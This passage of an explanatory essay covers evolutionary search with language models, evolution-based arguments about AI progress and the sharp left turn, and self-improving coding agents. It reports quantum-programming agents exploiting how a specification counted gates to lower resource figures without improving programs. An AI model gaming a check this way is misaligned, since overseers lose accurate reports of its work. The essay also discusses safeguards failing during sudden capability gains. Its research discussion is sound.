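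Selection can also reward luck when the scores are noisy. Gideoni and colleagues tested searches for programs that call a language model several times to answer competition mathematics questions. Each search scored candidate programs on 30 questions from 2024, asking each question three times. The selected programs scored more than ten percentage points lower on the questions from 2025. A simple majority vote, which was not selected by score, also dropped by about five points, probably because the new questions were harder.

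Luck could account for most of the remaining difference. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to 0.5 points would take about 60 answers per question. With three answers, it would be about 2.2 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good programs would score about five points above its true level. Testing more candidates would add more luck to the best score. Gideoni and colleagues retested the top 20% of candidates more thoroughly and found a program that held up on the new questions.

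### People who set the problem

The largest improvement in the study came from changing the search space. The goal in the uncertainty inequality problem is to find a function that makes a certain quantity as small as possible, and each candidate function is a sum of standard curves. The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, and every method in the table lowered it to 0.3521 by searching through sums of four curves. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight curves and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, each of the three methods they ran reached 0.3482, an improvement nearly twenty times as large as the one from better searching among sums of four curves.

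The better functions were outside the old search space, so no amount of variation or selection within it could have found them. A person had to notice the restriction. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes similar work by experts who used AlphaEvolve. They spent many months discovering constraints they had not written down and finding rewards that guided the system to valid solutions.

Advice in the prompt can matter as much as the choice of system. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice, such as placing larger circles towards the centre. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description of the problem. The same advice made both simple methods do slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that it was written to correct ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes. Differences between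 two systems' published results may therefore come from the advice in their prompts.

### The gap in eleven dimensions

The kissing number problem is the clearest exception to the close results. AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, while the methods given a $20 budget reached between 402 and 438, far below the already known 592. Gideoni and colleagues note that models often write out the spheres' positions directly instead of starting from a known arrangement, at least in their first answer. They expected repeated improvement to help on such a problem, but their sequential method did no better than independent sampling.

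AlphaEvolve probably had more money and more expert guidance, and either could explain the gap. The developers' own test suggests that evolution also contributed to its performance. In their technical paper on AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues switched off evolution, so that the model received the same starting program every time. Performance fell clearly on both tasks they tried, kissing numbers and matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve had set records on both, so the results may not hold across the more than 50 problems in its wider trial.

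Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold with larger budgets. They cite a study by Tsoukalas and colleagues of automated proofs, in which a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at a cost of hundreds of dollars per experiment. That study makes it less likely that $20 was too small a budget for evolution's advantage to appear, but it does not explain the kissing number result.

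### Formulas from data

Li (2026), in *Dictionaries, Not Darwin*, a preprint from July by a single author, reports an even closer match between evolution and fresh sampling. The task is to find a formula that fits a set of measurements and still works outside the range they cover. Li ran 25 problems three times each with a DeepSeek model, allowing 100 model calls per run:

| Method | Median error on new data | Runs solved, out of 75 |
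|---|---|---|
| Independent proposals | 0.049 | 16 |
| Proposals based on high-scoring parents | 0.045 | 16 |
| Instructions to combine several parents | 0.200 | 11 |

Li could largely predict a run's success from its first round. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful run, the successful run would have started with better proposals about 96% of the time.

The task may explain why parents helped so little. Many different formulas fit a small set of measurements almost equally well, so a high score is weak evidence that a formula is close to the true one. Selecting by score then gives the search little guidance, much as on a plateau. High-scoring parents should help more when the score measures exactly what the user wants, as with the sum of the circles' radii.

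Li proposes a rival method, PTB-Search, which solved 50 of the 75 runs. It breaks the 100 independent formulas into their separate terms and adds some generic ones. An ordinary search program then looks for a combination of up to six terms that fits the data well. This is still recombination and selection, but a conventional algorithm does both, and the language model only supplies some of the terms. Those terms were not much more useful than the generic ones. The model's terms alone solved 36 runs, and the generic terms alone solved 35. On a second set of problems, the generic terms alone solved 24 of 90 runs, compared with 23 for the full method.

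Li also added more generations to PTB-Search and found no reliable gain. In one version, the number of solved runs stayed between 47 and 51 over four generations, and in another it fell from 50 to 38. Li has a competing method, and so a reason to look for weaknesses in evolution, but fixed the budgets and wrote down how to interpret each possible result before running the experiments. A sample of 75 runs on 25 problems could still miss a small benefit from using parents.

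### Many small improvements

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (April 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues found more support for gradual improvement. They tested 15 models on eight tasks, including finding short routes between cities, writing prompts and packing items into bins. In each run, a model produced ten candidates per generation for 30 generations, with parents drawn from the best 20% of the population.

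Models that gave better answers without evolution usually finished with better results, but some models with nearly equal first answers had very different final results. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's rate of *breakthroughs*, meaning new best scores during a run, explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as its initial ability did. Successful runs tended to make frequent, small improvements, while weaker ones had an occasional large gain and then stalled.

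Part of this relationship is built in, because a final score is the starting score plus all the improvements along the way, so a run that improves often will usually finish higher. A better measure is how often a model's new candidates beat the parents in their prompt. When Zhang and colleagues added this measure to a statistical model that already included initial ability and the size of the changes, the share of variation it explained rose from 20% to 37%.

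On three of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues also paired two models with similar initial ability, one good at improving parents and one poor at it, and varied the share of candidates each produced. As the poorer model's share increased, results became steadily worse on the routes and the bins, and less consistently so on the prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the paired models may have differed in other ways, but this is still good evidence that skill at refining a given candidate differs from skill at writing one from scratch.

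In Zhang and colleagues' runs, novelty did not predict success, though unusual candidates were more likely to lead to a new best score when the search was concentrated in a small region. Rewarding novelty had worked well for the maze robots. The two results are compatible if Zhang and colleagues' tasks are less deceptive than the harder maze.

The study provides little evidence on whether evolution beats independent sampling, because every run used selection. Zhang and colleagues measured initial ability with only 12 samples, while an evolutionary run produced 300, so nobody knows how well the best of 300 independent samples would have done.

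The disagreement with Gideoni and colleagues may come partly from the form of the candidates. In the route task, the model writes the route itself, and swapping two cities often makes a good route slightly better. In circle packing, the model can write a program that makes thousands of small adjustments on its own. If this explanation is right, repeated rounds with the language model should matter more for routes than for packings. None of these studies tests it directly.

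Most of the models are also old. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 models, among others, and Gideoni and colleagues limited Gemini 2.5 to 1,024 tokens of reasoning per program. Newer models could change the comparison in either direction, because better first answers would help independent sampling, while better diagnosis of why earlier programs failed would help evolution.

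### Quantum programs with proofs

In November 2026, researchers at Google applied a much newer model, Gemini 4, to programs for quantum computers. These computers may one day simulate molecules and materials that are too complex for conventional machines, but the programs for this need far more resources than early quantum computers will have. Most of the programs are also too large to run today, even in simulation, so an evaluator cannot test them by running them.

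Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, replaced the test run with a mathematical proof. People first write a specification in Lean that defines what the program must do and how to measure its resource use. For most of the problems, this measure is the number of *qubits*, the basic units of quantum information, multiplied by the number of T gates, a particularly resource-intensive operation. Teams of AI agents then write programs, along with proofs that each one is correct and uses no more resources than the agents claim. A separate program checks every proof against the original specification.

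The agents reduced the resources needed to simulate how fusion fuel absorbs energy by a factor of 11.8. The reduction was 8.2-fold for a photochemistry simulation and 2.5-fold for a calculation on an enzyme that breaks down medicines. The largest reduction, 290-fold compared with a design published in 2018, was for the arcsine, a function that many quantum algorithms use to load numbers. The arcsine was also the only problem where conventional computers could test a restricted class of programs within seconds. The agents achieved a 260-fold reduction, nearly all of the gain, with those quick tests. Lifting the restriction and using proofs then reduced the resources needed by another 11%.

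Nobody has run the programs on a quantum computer, as Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026) notes. The proofs make the resource figures much more reliable than ordinary estimates, but only if the specification is right. In some cases, agents exploited how a specification counted a certain type of gate, which lowered the official resource figure without improving the program. The researchers and the agents then had to revise the specification.

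Several teams worked on each problem and shared their progress through a wiki, which held the best verified programs, reusable pieces of proof and notes on failed approaches. The teams also met in virtual conferences to discuss ideas they had not yet proved, every four hours according to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026). A note explaining why one shortcut could not work stopped two proposals from other teams.

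In the photochemistry problem, the lead changed teams eight times after the first team's initial run, and the final program combined techniques from three teams. Its largest single saving, 34%, came from an idea that one team suggested at a conference and another refined and proved. In the fusion problem, teams recorded their improvements in wiki entries that every team could build on. Over five entries, they reduced a shared block of working memory from 288 qubits to 231, and later to 210.

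Shirobokov and colleagues traced the source of the idea behind each cost reduction when teams could share ideas through both a wiki and conferences. On average across the three scientific problems, 61% of the reduction came from ideas within the team that made it, 15% from the wiki and 24% from conferences. The share from other teams ranged from 13% in the fusion problem, which had the largest overall reduction, to 63% in the enzyme problem. They add that credit is often hard to divide because one proof can combine ideas from several places.

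These records are strong evidence that the agents built on earlier results, including other teams' results, but they do not show how much the agents gained by doing so. A team that took an idea from the wiki might have found it alone a day later, or might never have found it. The 61% from within teams does not measure independent sampling, because a team also builds on its own earlier programs. The paper's main results include no run in which the teams had the same total computing but could not share, and none that spent it all on fresh attempts from the original program.

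## What human evolution implies about AI

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer, and two arguments about AI are based on this history. The first is that if such a crude search could find intelligence, engineers should be able to find it too. The second is that human capabilities grew slowly for millions of years and then very fast, so AI capabilities may do the same. Both arguments depend on the space evolution searched, what it selected for and what each generation inherited from the last.

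### If blind search could do it

In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared artificial intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people built aircraft, and he thought animal intelligence should likewise give engineers confidence that machines could be intelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar argument in 2010.

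Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution. In the general version, evolution's success shows that designs for intelligence cannot be too hard to find, so engineers will probably find one by some method. In the specific version, engineers will rerun evolution's search with evolutionary algorithms on fast computers.

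Both versions assume that the search landscape let evolution get from simple nervous systems to human brains without extraordinary luck. The general version also needs some optimism about engineers, which Shulman and Bostrom point out has to come from outside the argument. Someone optimistic enough about engineers does not need evolution as evidence.

For the specific version, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to simulate every nervous system in evolutionary history. The world has about 10^19 insects. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, they have 10^24 in total, which Shulman and Bostrom multiplied by ten to cover other animals. Simulating a billion years of this in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. (The computing requirements they list per neuron imply a lower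 end nearer 10^34.) The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, and at that rate reaching even 10^34 would have taken 120 years.

An engineer could avoid much of this work by rewarding intelligence directly, with tests that become gradually harder. Natural selection also acts on immune systems, digestion and everything else that affects reproduction. It may even act against intelligence, because a larger brain uses more energy and a short-lived animal has little time to benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such improvements on natural selection would reduce the work by five orders of magnitude or 25, so they doubted that the specific version succeeds.

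Training modern language models takes far less computation than that estimate. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations in total, while a year at 10^34 operations per second comes to 3 × 10^41. But this comparison does not fully test the estimate, because GPT-4 learned from text that people had written and so inherited many of the results of human evolution and culture. A system that reached similar abilities without any human data would be better evidence for the specific version.

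### Why our existence is weak evidence

The premise about the landscape is hard to support. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life and the possibility that it develops on only one such planet in 10^1000, a rarity of about 3,300 bits. In both cases, anyone who asks how common intelligence is lives on a planet where it evolved. This is an *observation selection effect*. Lenski's laboratory could compare the one flask that evolved citrate use with the eleven that had not, but nobody has a record of the planets where intelligence failed to evolve.

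Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You know this and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers. If the coin lands heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it lands tails, only 1% of people are. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, so heads and tails are equally likely once you learn it.

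The two rules give very different results when applied to evolution. With self-sampling alone, our existence doesn't favor either easy or hard evolution, because in both cases all evolved observers come from planets where evolution succeeded. With self-indication, someone who had thought the two equally likely should now consider easy evolution 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution, because it would produce that many times more observers like us. This would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Self-indication also implies that anyone who gives some chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. These consequences are good reasons not to rest the case for AI on self-indication.

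Even with self-sampling alone, intelligent animals on other branches of the tree of life are evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because observers are only guaranteed to find it in their own lineage. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. Evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a very simple nervous system therefore probably did not require extreme luck.

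This argument still has several gaps. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and neurons may have been very hard to evolve. The way an octopus brain works may also prevent any series of small improvements from turning it into a human one, just as a chess program cannot easily become a scientist. And no other species has reached human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that this last fact is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. Humans have already outlasted all the other hominids.

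### A calculation with hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued from timing that intelligent life is rare. Evolution took about as long to produce humans, within a factor of two or so, as the sun will keep shining steadily. Carter saw no reason why a biological process and the life of a star should take similar times. If evolution usually produced observers much faster, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter thought the best explanation was that evolution usually takes far longer, so most planets run out of time and the few that produce observers tend to do so late.

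In his model, evolution has to pass through a few *hard steps*, necessary changes whose average waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. As *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* explains, all other steps are treated as fast enough to ignore. Suppose a step has the same small chance every year and an average wait of A years. The chance that it happens within t years is then about t/A. For n such steps that must happen in order, the chance of completing all of them is about

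t^n / (n! × A1 × A2 × … × An)

Now consider only the planets that finish within the habitable period T. The share of them that finish by time t is

(t/T)^n

The waiting times have cancelled out. The average time left over is T/(n + 1), because the steps divide the period into n + 1 parts of equal average length. The Earth has been habitable for about 4.4 billion years on the figures that the economist Robin Hanson used in 1998, and has about 1.1 billion years left, so t/T is 0.8:

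| Number of hard steps | Average time left over | Chance of finishing at least 1.1 billion years early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80% |
| 2 | 1.8 billion years | 64% |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 41% |
| 7 | 690 million years | 21% |
| 20 | 260 million years | 1.2% |
| 100 | 54 million years | 2 × 10^-8 % |

The dates fit a handful of hard steps but not a hundred, and we can infer almost nothing from them about how hard each step was. Hanson explained this with a burglar who has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. Suppose there are two locks, which take 10 hours and 100 hours on average. About one burglar in 2,000 succeeds. If the slower lock takes a million years instead, only about one in 180 billion does. In both cases the successful burglars spend about twenty minutes on each lock and have twenty minutes left, so you could not tell from their times which pair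 of locks they had faced.

A single step with a chance of one in 10^1000 would therefore be consistent with Earth's history. The model is more useful for estimating when the hard steps happened than how improbable they were. If there were seven hard steps and the last one produced humans, the chance that another hard step fell within the six million years since our split from chimpanzees is under 1%. Hard steps that came before nervous systems, such as the origin of life, would not make AI harder to build, since engineers can skip them.

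### Waiting for the planet

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reject Carter's assumption that the planet did not hold evolution back. They propose that Earth's surface was unsuitable for complex cells, animals and people until life and geology had changed it, and that each of these evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed. If so, humans appeared late because Earth became suitable for them late. They also argue that a unique evolutionary change need not have been improbable. They present their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have disproved that model.

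Hanson (2025) replies in *Life Without Hard Steps?* He grants that any one of the known changes might have waited for the right environment, but objects to explaining all of them this way. The gaps between the major changes are roughly equal to each other and to the time Earth has left. A few hard steps would produce this pattern, but without them it would be a coincidence. Hanson also asks why the universe looks empty if intelligent life evolves easily. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* likewise treats the lack of alien visitors as evidence for the hard-steps model.

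The equal gaps are weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, because researchers disagree about which changes belong on the list. Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists and found between two and nine steps on each, even after merging overlapping steps. The time Earth has left is a better test because researchers don't choose it, but it is only one data point.

Telescopes could provide better evidence. In a passage Hanson quotes, Mills and colleagues expect that older Earth-like planets will commonly have developed atmospheres like those of Earth's later history. If astronomers find many such atmospheres, the changes that produced them were probably easy. That would support the landscape premise only indirectly, since a planet can have plenty of oxygen without brains having evolved there. Evidence about brains would have to come from neuroscience or AI.

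### The short distance from apes to humans

Even if the search for intelligence is feasible, progress could be gradual or sudden. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this on a blog in 2008 (published as a book by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013). Yudkowsky argued that turning an ape's brain into a human one did not take exponentially more natural selection. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, but only humans have built cities and spacecraft. He concluded that modest improvements to a mind can have enormous effects, and that an AI able to improve its own design might go from limited to overwhelming abilities in weeks or hours.

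In 2022, Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at the institute, named the idea the *sharp left turn*. In such a turn, an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many fields at once, while the methods that had kept its behaviour in line with its developers' wishes stop working. The comparison with evolution supports both parts of this prediction, but only the gain in abilities concerns the power of search.

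Yudkowsky's main premise is that a much more capable design lies close to an ape's in the search space. He must also assume that small changes to AI designs can produce similarly large gains in capability, although AI developers start from a different design and change it in different ways.

Hanson replied in 2008 that the great human advantage was culture, which let people copy and combine one another's discoveries. On this account, our power comes from a vast number of small innovations rather than one excellent brain design. He therefore expected AI projects to advance by borrowing and trading improvements too, so no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world.

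Hanson did not rule out fast growth. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years after the spread of farming and every 15 years in the industrial era. Another speed-up of similar size would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. In this scenario, the whole economy would grow at this rate, rather than a single machine.

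The history of AI can help decide between Yudkowsky's account and Hanson's. Yudkowsky's would fit better if most progress came from a few design changes that improved every ability at once and that other developers could not copy, while Hanson's would fit better if it came from many separate improvements that spread quickly between companies.

### What evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a different explanation in a 2018 essay on the speed of AI progress. Natural selection in chimpanzees favoured skill at finding food, avoiding predators and winning mates, which overlaps only a little with the abilities behind science and technology. Simple changes that would have greatly improved an ape's technological ability could therefore go unused for millions of years. Once human ancestors had enough culture for technological ability to be useful, selection began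 to favour it, and it improved quickly.

Technological ability can suddenly start rising faster without anything unusual in the landscape. Suppose selection raises reproductive success by half a standard deviation per generation, and technological ability has a correlation of 0.1 with reproductive success. If offspring fully inherit both traits, technological ability rises by only 0.05 standard deviations per generation. If circumstances then change so that technological ability itself determines who reproduces, it rises ten times as fast.

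Christiano accepted Yudkowsky's premise that a small change to an ape's brain could have large effects, but disputed that the same holds for AI. Developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, and would normally adopt any simple change that made a system much more useful as soon as they found it. He therefore expected that a slightly weaker AI would already be transforming the economy before any extremely powerful AI was built.

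Christiano also made this testable by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year. If annual growth jumped straight from a few per cent to 100%, he would have been wrong about the pace, at least as measured by the economy.

Christiano's premise about selection pressure is mostly right, but developers do not always select for usefulness. A base model learns to predict text, and many of its useful abilities are by-products. For example, some models became much better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step, a gain that nobody had yet exploited. Selecting for the right thing does not remove every plateau either. The networks that suddenly learned sparse parity had practised exactly that task from the beginning. Christiano's argument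 gives us reason to think a long-neglected source of large gains is less likely, but it does not guarantee a smooth landscape.

### Lost at the end of every life

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) attributes humans' sudden gains in capability almost entirely to a change in what each generation inherits. An animal learns throughout its life, but its offspring inherit only its genes and have to learn almost everything again. Humans overcame this limit when they began to pass on knowledge through culture. This required no sudden improvement in the brain, because brains had been learning quickly all along.

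Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution, even if only one ten-thousandth of what a person learns survives in the culture. The estimate assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, so one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one.

This comparison is based on a guess that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection. MacKay estimated that selection could add around ten thousand bits per generation to the human genome. If an update in the brain adds only one bit, culture's advantage shrinks from 100,000-fold to about tenfold. Culture would still have an advantage, as Pope argues, but the size of the jump depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured.

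Pope argues that AI training wastes no comparable amount of learning. It would if developers trained millions of small models for a long time, deleted each one, and carried over only a slight adjustment to the design of the next. In practice, they use most of their computing power to train one large model. He doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power in total to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run.

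Developers train each new model from scratch, so they seem to discard what the old one learned. Pope argues that this loses little, because each leading model uses far more computing than the one before. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only 11% as much as the newest.

He still considers fast progress possible. AI systems could speed up the development of their successors by contributing to AI research, or they could gather new training data for themselves much faster than human scientists do. He expects either to produce a smaller jump than culture did for humans, because neither would release a learning process thousands of times faster than anything before it.

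One reader of Pope's post pointed out that humans have had at least two jumps in capability. A later one came with farming and complex societies, long after people had begun to pass on knowledge. Pope's account explains why culture made rapid progress possible, but not why that progress later accelerated again. Hanson's growth figures show the same acceleration.

### How much the human jump can prove

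Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied that Pope went too far in calling evolution no evidence at all. He argued that if civilisation had developed through steady gains over millions of years, people would reasonably expect AI to progress more steadily too, so the jump that did happen must be at least slight evidence that AI will progress less steadily.

Pope answered in terms of probability. The human jump supports a general tendency towards sudden gains only if it would have been less likely without one:

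new odds = old odds × P(jump, given a general tendency) / P(jump, given no such tendency)

Soares treats the lower probability as close to zero, which makes the evidence very strong. Pope thinks culture was bound to produce a jump, so both probabilities are close to one and the odds do not change. If culture alone would have produced a jump half the time, the odds would double. Mowshowitz is right that any value below one leaves some evidence, though it may be very little, as Pope argues. Pope also said that if civilisation had developed slowly and steadily, this would contradict almost everything he believes about how such processes gain capabilities.

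Mowshowitz also questioned the difference between AI and culture, arguing that AI systems that improve the training of other AI systems resemble people who work out how to teach other people. If these systems could do research at a human level, but much faster and in many copies, he saw no reason why progress wouldn't speed up by orders of magnitude. This argument doesn't rely on evolution as evidence, and researchers can test it directly by measuring how much AI is accelerating AI research. Pope had already allowed for this route to faster progress. In his answer, he stressed that a sharp left turn requires both fast progress and the failure of existing safeguards.

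The AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputed this history, arguing that animals could pass on information without genes long before humans existed. Many learn by imitating their parents, and beavers leave dams for their offspring. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in certain brain areas respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action. Kulveit took this as a sign that imitation can pass on a lot of information. If animals had these abilities long before humans existed, a lack of them cannot explain why human progress took off so late.

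Earlier channels and a later jump can both be real, however, because small losses add up over generations. Suppose a group invents ten new skills in each generation and passes on a share q of all its skills. Its stock of skills settles at

10 / (1 − q)

which is 20 if half the skills survive each generation, 100 if 90% do and 1,000 if 99% do. A species that already passes on half of what it knows can therefore become fifty times as knowledgeable through better transmission alone. Imitation and beaver dams do not refute Pope unless they let animals build on earlier discoveries over many generations, and Kulveit gave little evidence of that.

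Kulveit's alternative explanation challenges Pope's conclusion more seriously. Culture may be a second evolutionary process, in which ideas vary, compete and spread from brain to brain. It could have begun when each idea first produced, on average, more than one lasting copy. Kulveit imagined a world where repeating a particular 128-bit string gives the speaker a large advantage. Creatures there might be well able to learn from one another and still gain nothing until one of them came across the string.

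This moves the explanation from inheritance back to the search landscape. A specific 128-bit string is nearly as rare as Dawkins's line from *Hamlet*, and blind search would almost never find it without stepping stones. Kulveit claimed only that nobody knows enough to rule out culture having begun this way. Archaeological evidence that tools and skills accumulated gradually as teaching improved would favour Pope's explanation, while evidence of a long standstill among people who could already teach well would favour Kulveit's. Such evidence is limited because most early skills left no trace.

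### Learning without a teacher

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, also objected to Pope's claim that AI has no gap to close. If a group of mathematicians spends a month locked in a building with pens and paper, they come out knowing more mathematics. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, similarly taught itself chess and other board games by playing against itself, and reached superhuman strength within days. Byrnes argued in 2023 that language models couldn't teach themselves like this. They could work on a problem within one conversation, but nobody knew how to use that work to improve their weights without limit. If someone solved this, he thought, progress could be very fast.

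Kulveit made the same point with a simple test, in which someone explains something new to GPT-4, then opens a new conversation to see whether the model retained it. Language models resemble Pope's animals in that much of what they work out disappears when the conversation ends. Pope compared the computing used in successive training runs but did not count what models learn and lose while people are using them.

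Pope replied that to learn by itself, a system must be able to tell its better outputs from its worse ones, so that it can train on the better ones. In chess, the rules decide who has won, and a computer can check a mathematical proof, but most scientific theories and engineering designs have no test as quick and reliable. A system that trains on its own judgement will eventually favour outputs that it rates highly but that are not good, and then it stops improving.

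Byrnes returned to the subject in a January 2025 review, where he listed three ingredients of open-ended progress: generating ideas, selecting among them and accumulating the ones that work. Human science and biological evolution both have all three. His worry about the sharp left turn was that an AI system with all three would keep producing ideas and options that its developers had never tested it on.

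Language models can already generate plenty of ideas, so Byrnes and Pope disagree about the other two ingredients, selection and accumulation. Pope doubts whether a system can judge its own work outside games and proofs, while Byrnes is more concerned with accumulation. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has since supplied both ingredients in mathematics and programming, where checkers are available. Google's quantum programming agents kept their results in a shared wiki without changing any weights. Neither example shows that progress can continue without limit or in fields without checkers.

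Researchers could measure the gap that Pope thinks is absent by giving two copies of the same system identical problems and computing power for several months, and letting only one copy keep what it learns. If that copy's lead soon levelled off, Pope's claim would look sound for that kind of system. If the lead kept growing, especially on problems without an automatic checker, current AI would be losing something like the learning that animals lost before culture.

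## AI systems that search for better AI systems

AI research is also a search, in which researchers propose changes to a model or the software around it, test them and build on the ones that work. Most of the searches described so far, such as Dawkins's program, made new candidates in the same way throughout. But when an AI system helps build AI systems, a good result may improve the next proposals or make the next tests faster. AlphaEvolve has already done this on a small scale by cutting 1% from the training time of the Gemini models, which write its proposals.

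People call this feedback *recursive self-improvement*. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people use the term for any feedback, and others only for progress that is fully automatic or faster than exponential. The speed of progress depends on how strong the feedback is.

### Coding agents that edit themselves

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead. Their system, the DGM, starts with one *coding agent*, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. It then repeats three steps:

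1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores raise an agent's chance and existing children lower it, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent studies the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The agents had gained more precise editing tools and would attempt a task several times, then choose the best attempt. The DGM searched only for better programs around the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which stayed the same throughout.

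Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts removed. Polyglot is a second set of tasks, in several programming languages:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the newest working agent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

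The search made almost no progress without the archive. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so its lineage crossed fitness valleys, as the programs in Avida did.

Self-improvement can explain at most 11 of the 30 points gained, because an ordinary search in which the starting agent made every change still gained 19. More direct evidence that the agents became better at making changes is that 51% of the full DGM's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made them.

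Part of the gain was probably luck. The best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks were no easier than the rest.

The discoveries also carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, while the starting agent solved 19%. On Polyglot, the best agent gained only about one percentage point when moved to either of two Claude models.

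### Testing the improver

The DGM's score measures programming ability. Using it to choose agents that are better at improving themselves makes sense only if programming and self-improvement require the same skills, which is plausible when the agent improves itself by programming. For other tasks, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes the changes.

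To test that procedure separately, the researchers took improvers that had developed while working on paper reviews and robot training, froze them, and gave each 50 rounds to improve a simple agent that grades answers to olympiad mathematics problems. The grader's median score rose from 0 to 0.62, but it stayed at 0 when the original improver was given the same 50 rounds. The frozen improvers had already built a memory of past attempts and a log of scores, which are useful for any task.

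This is the best evidence so far that such a system can get better at improving, but the size of the effect is misleading. The simple grader scored 0 because it did not give its answers in the required format, so some of the gain came from fixing the format. Experience gave improvers a head start, but when Zhang and colleagues let them keep changing for 200 rounds, the experienced ones reached 0.64 and the inexperienced ones 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating progress.

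In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI (2026) applied the method to an agent that does AI research. Weco had spent two years developing such an agent by hand. Starting from a simplified version, the system proposed 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven. The agent's score on hidden test data rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the hand-built agent. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat the hand-built one.

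Seven successive improvements sound like a trend, but blind sampling produces records too. If 100 agents had independent random scores, the second would beat the first half the time, the third would be the best so far a third of the time, and so on. The expected number of new records is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the three runs averaged 4.3. The timing of the rewrites is better evidence of cumulative progress than their number. The main run set five records after the 25th agent, while independent draws would be expected to set only about 1.4, because they set most of their records early.

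Srikanth and colleagues also put one of the new agents in charge of the rewriting. It found further improvements, but they could not tell whether it was better at this than the hand-built agent. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends comparing the old and new improvers in all such systems, with both starting from the same point and using equal resources.

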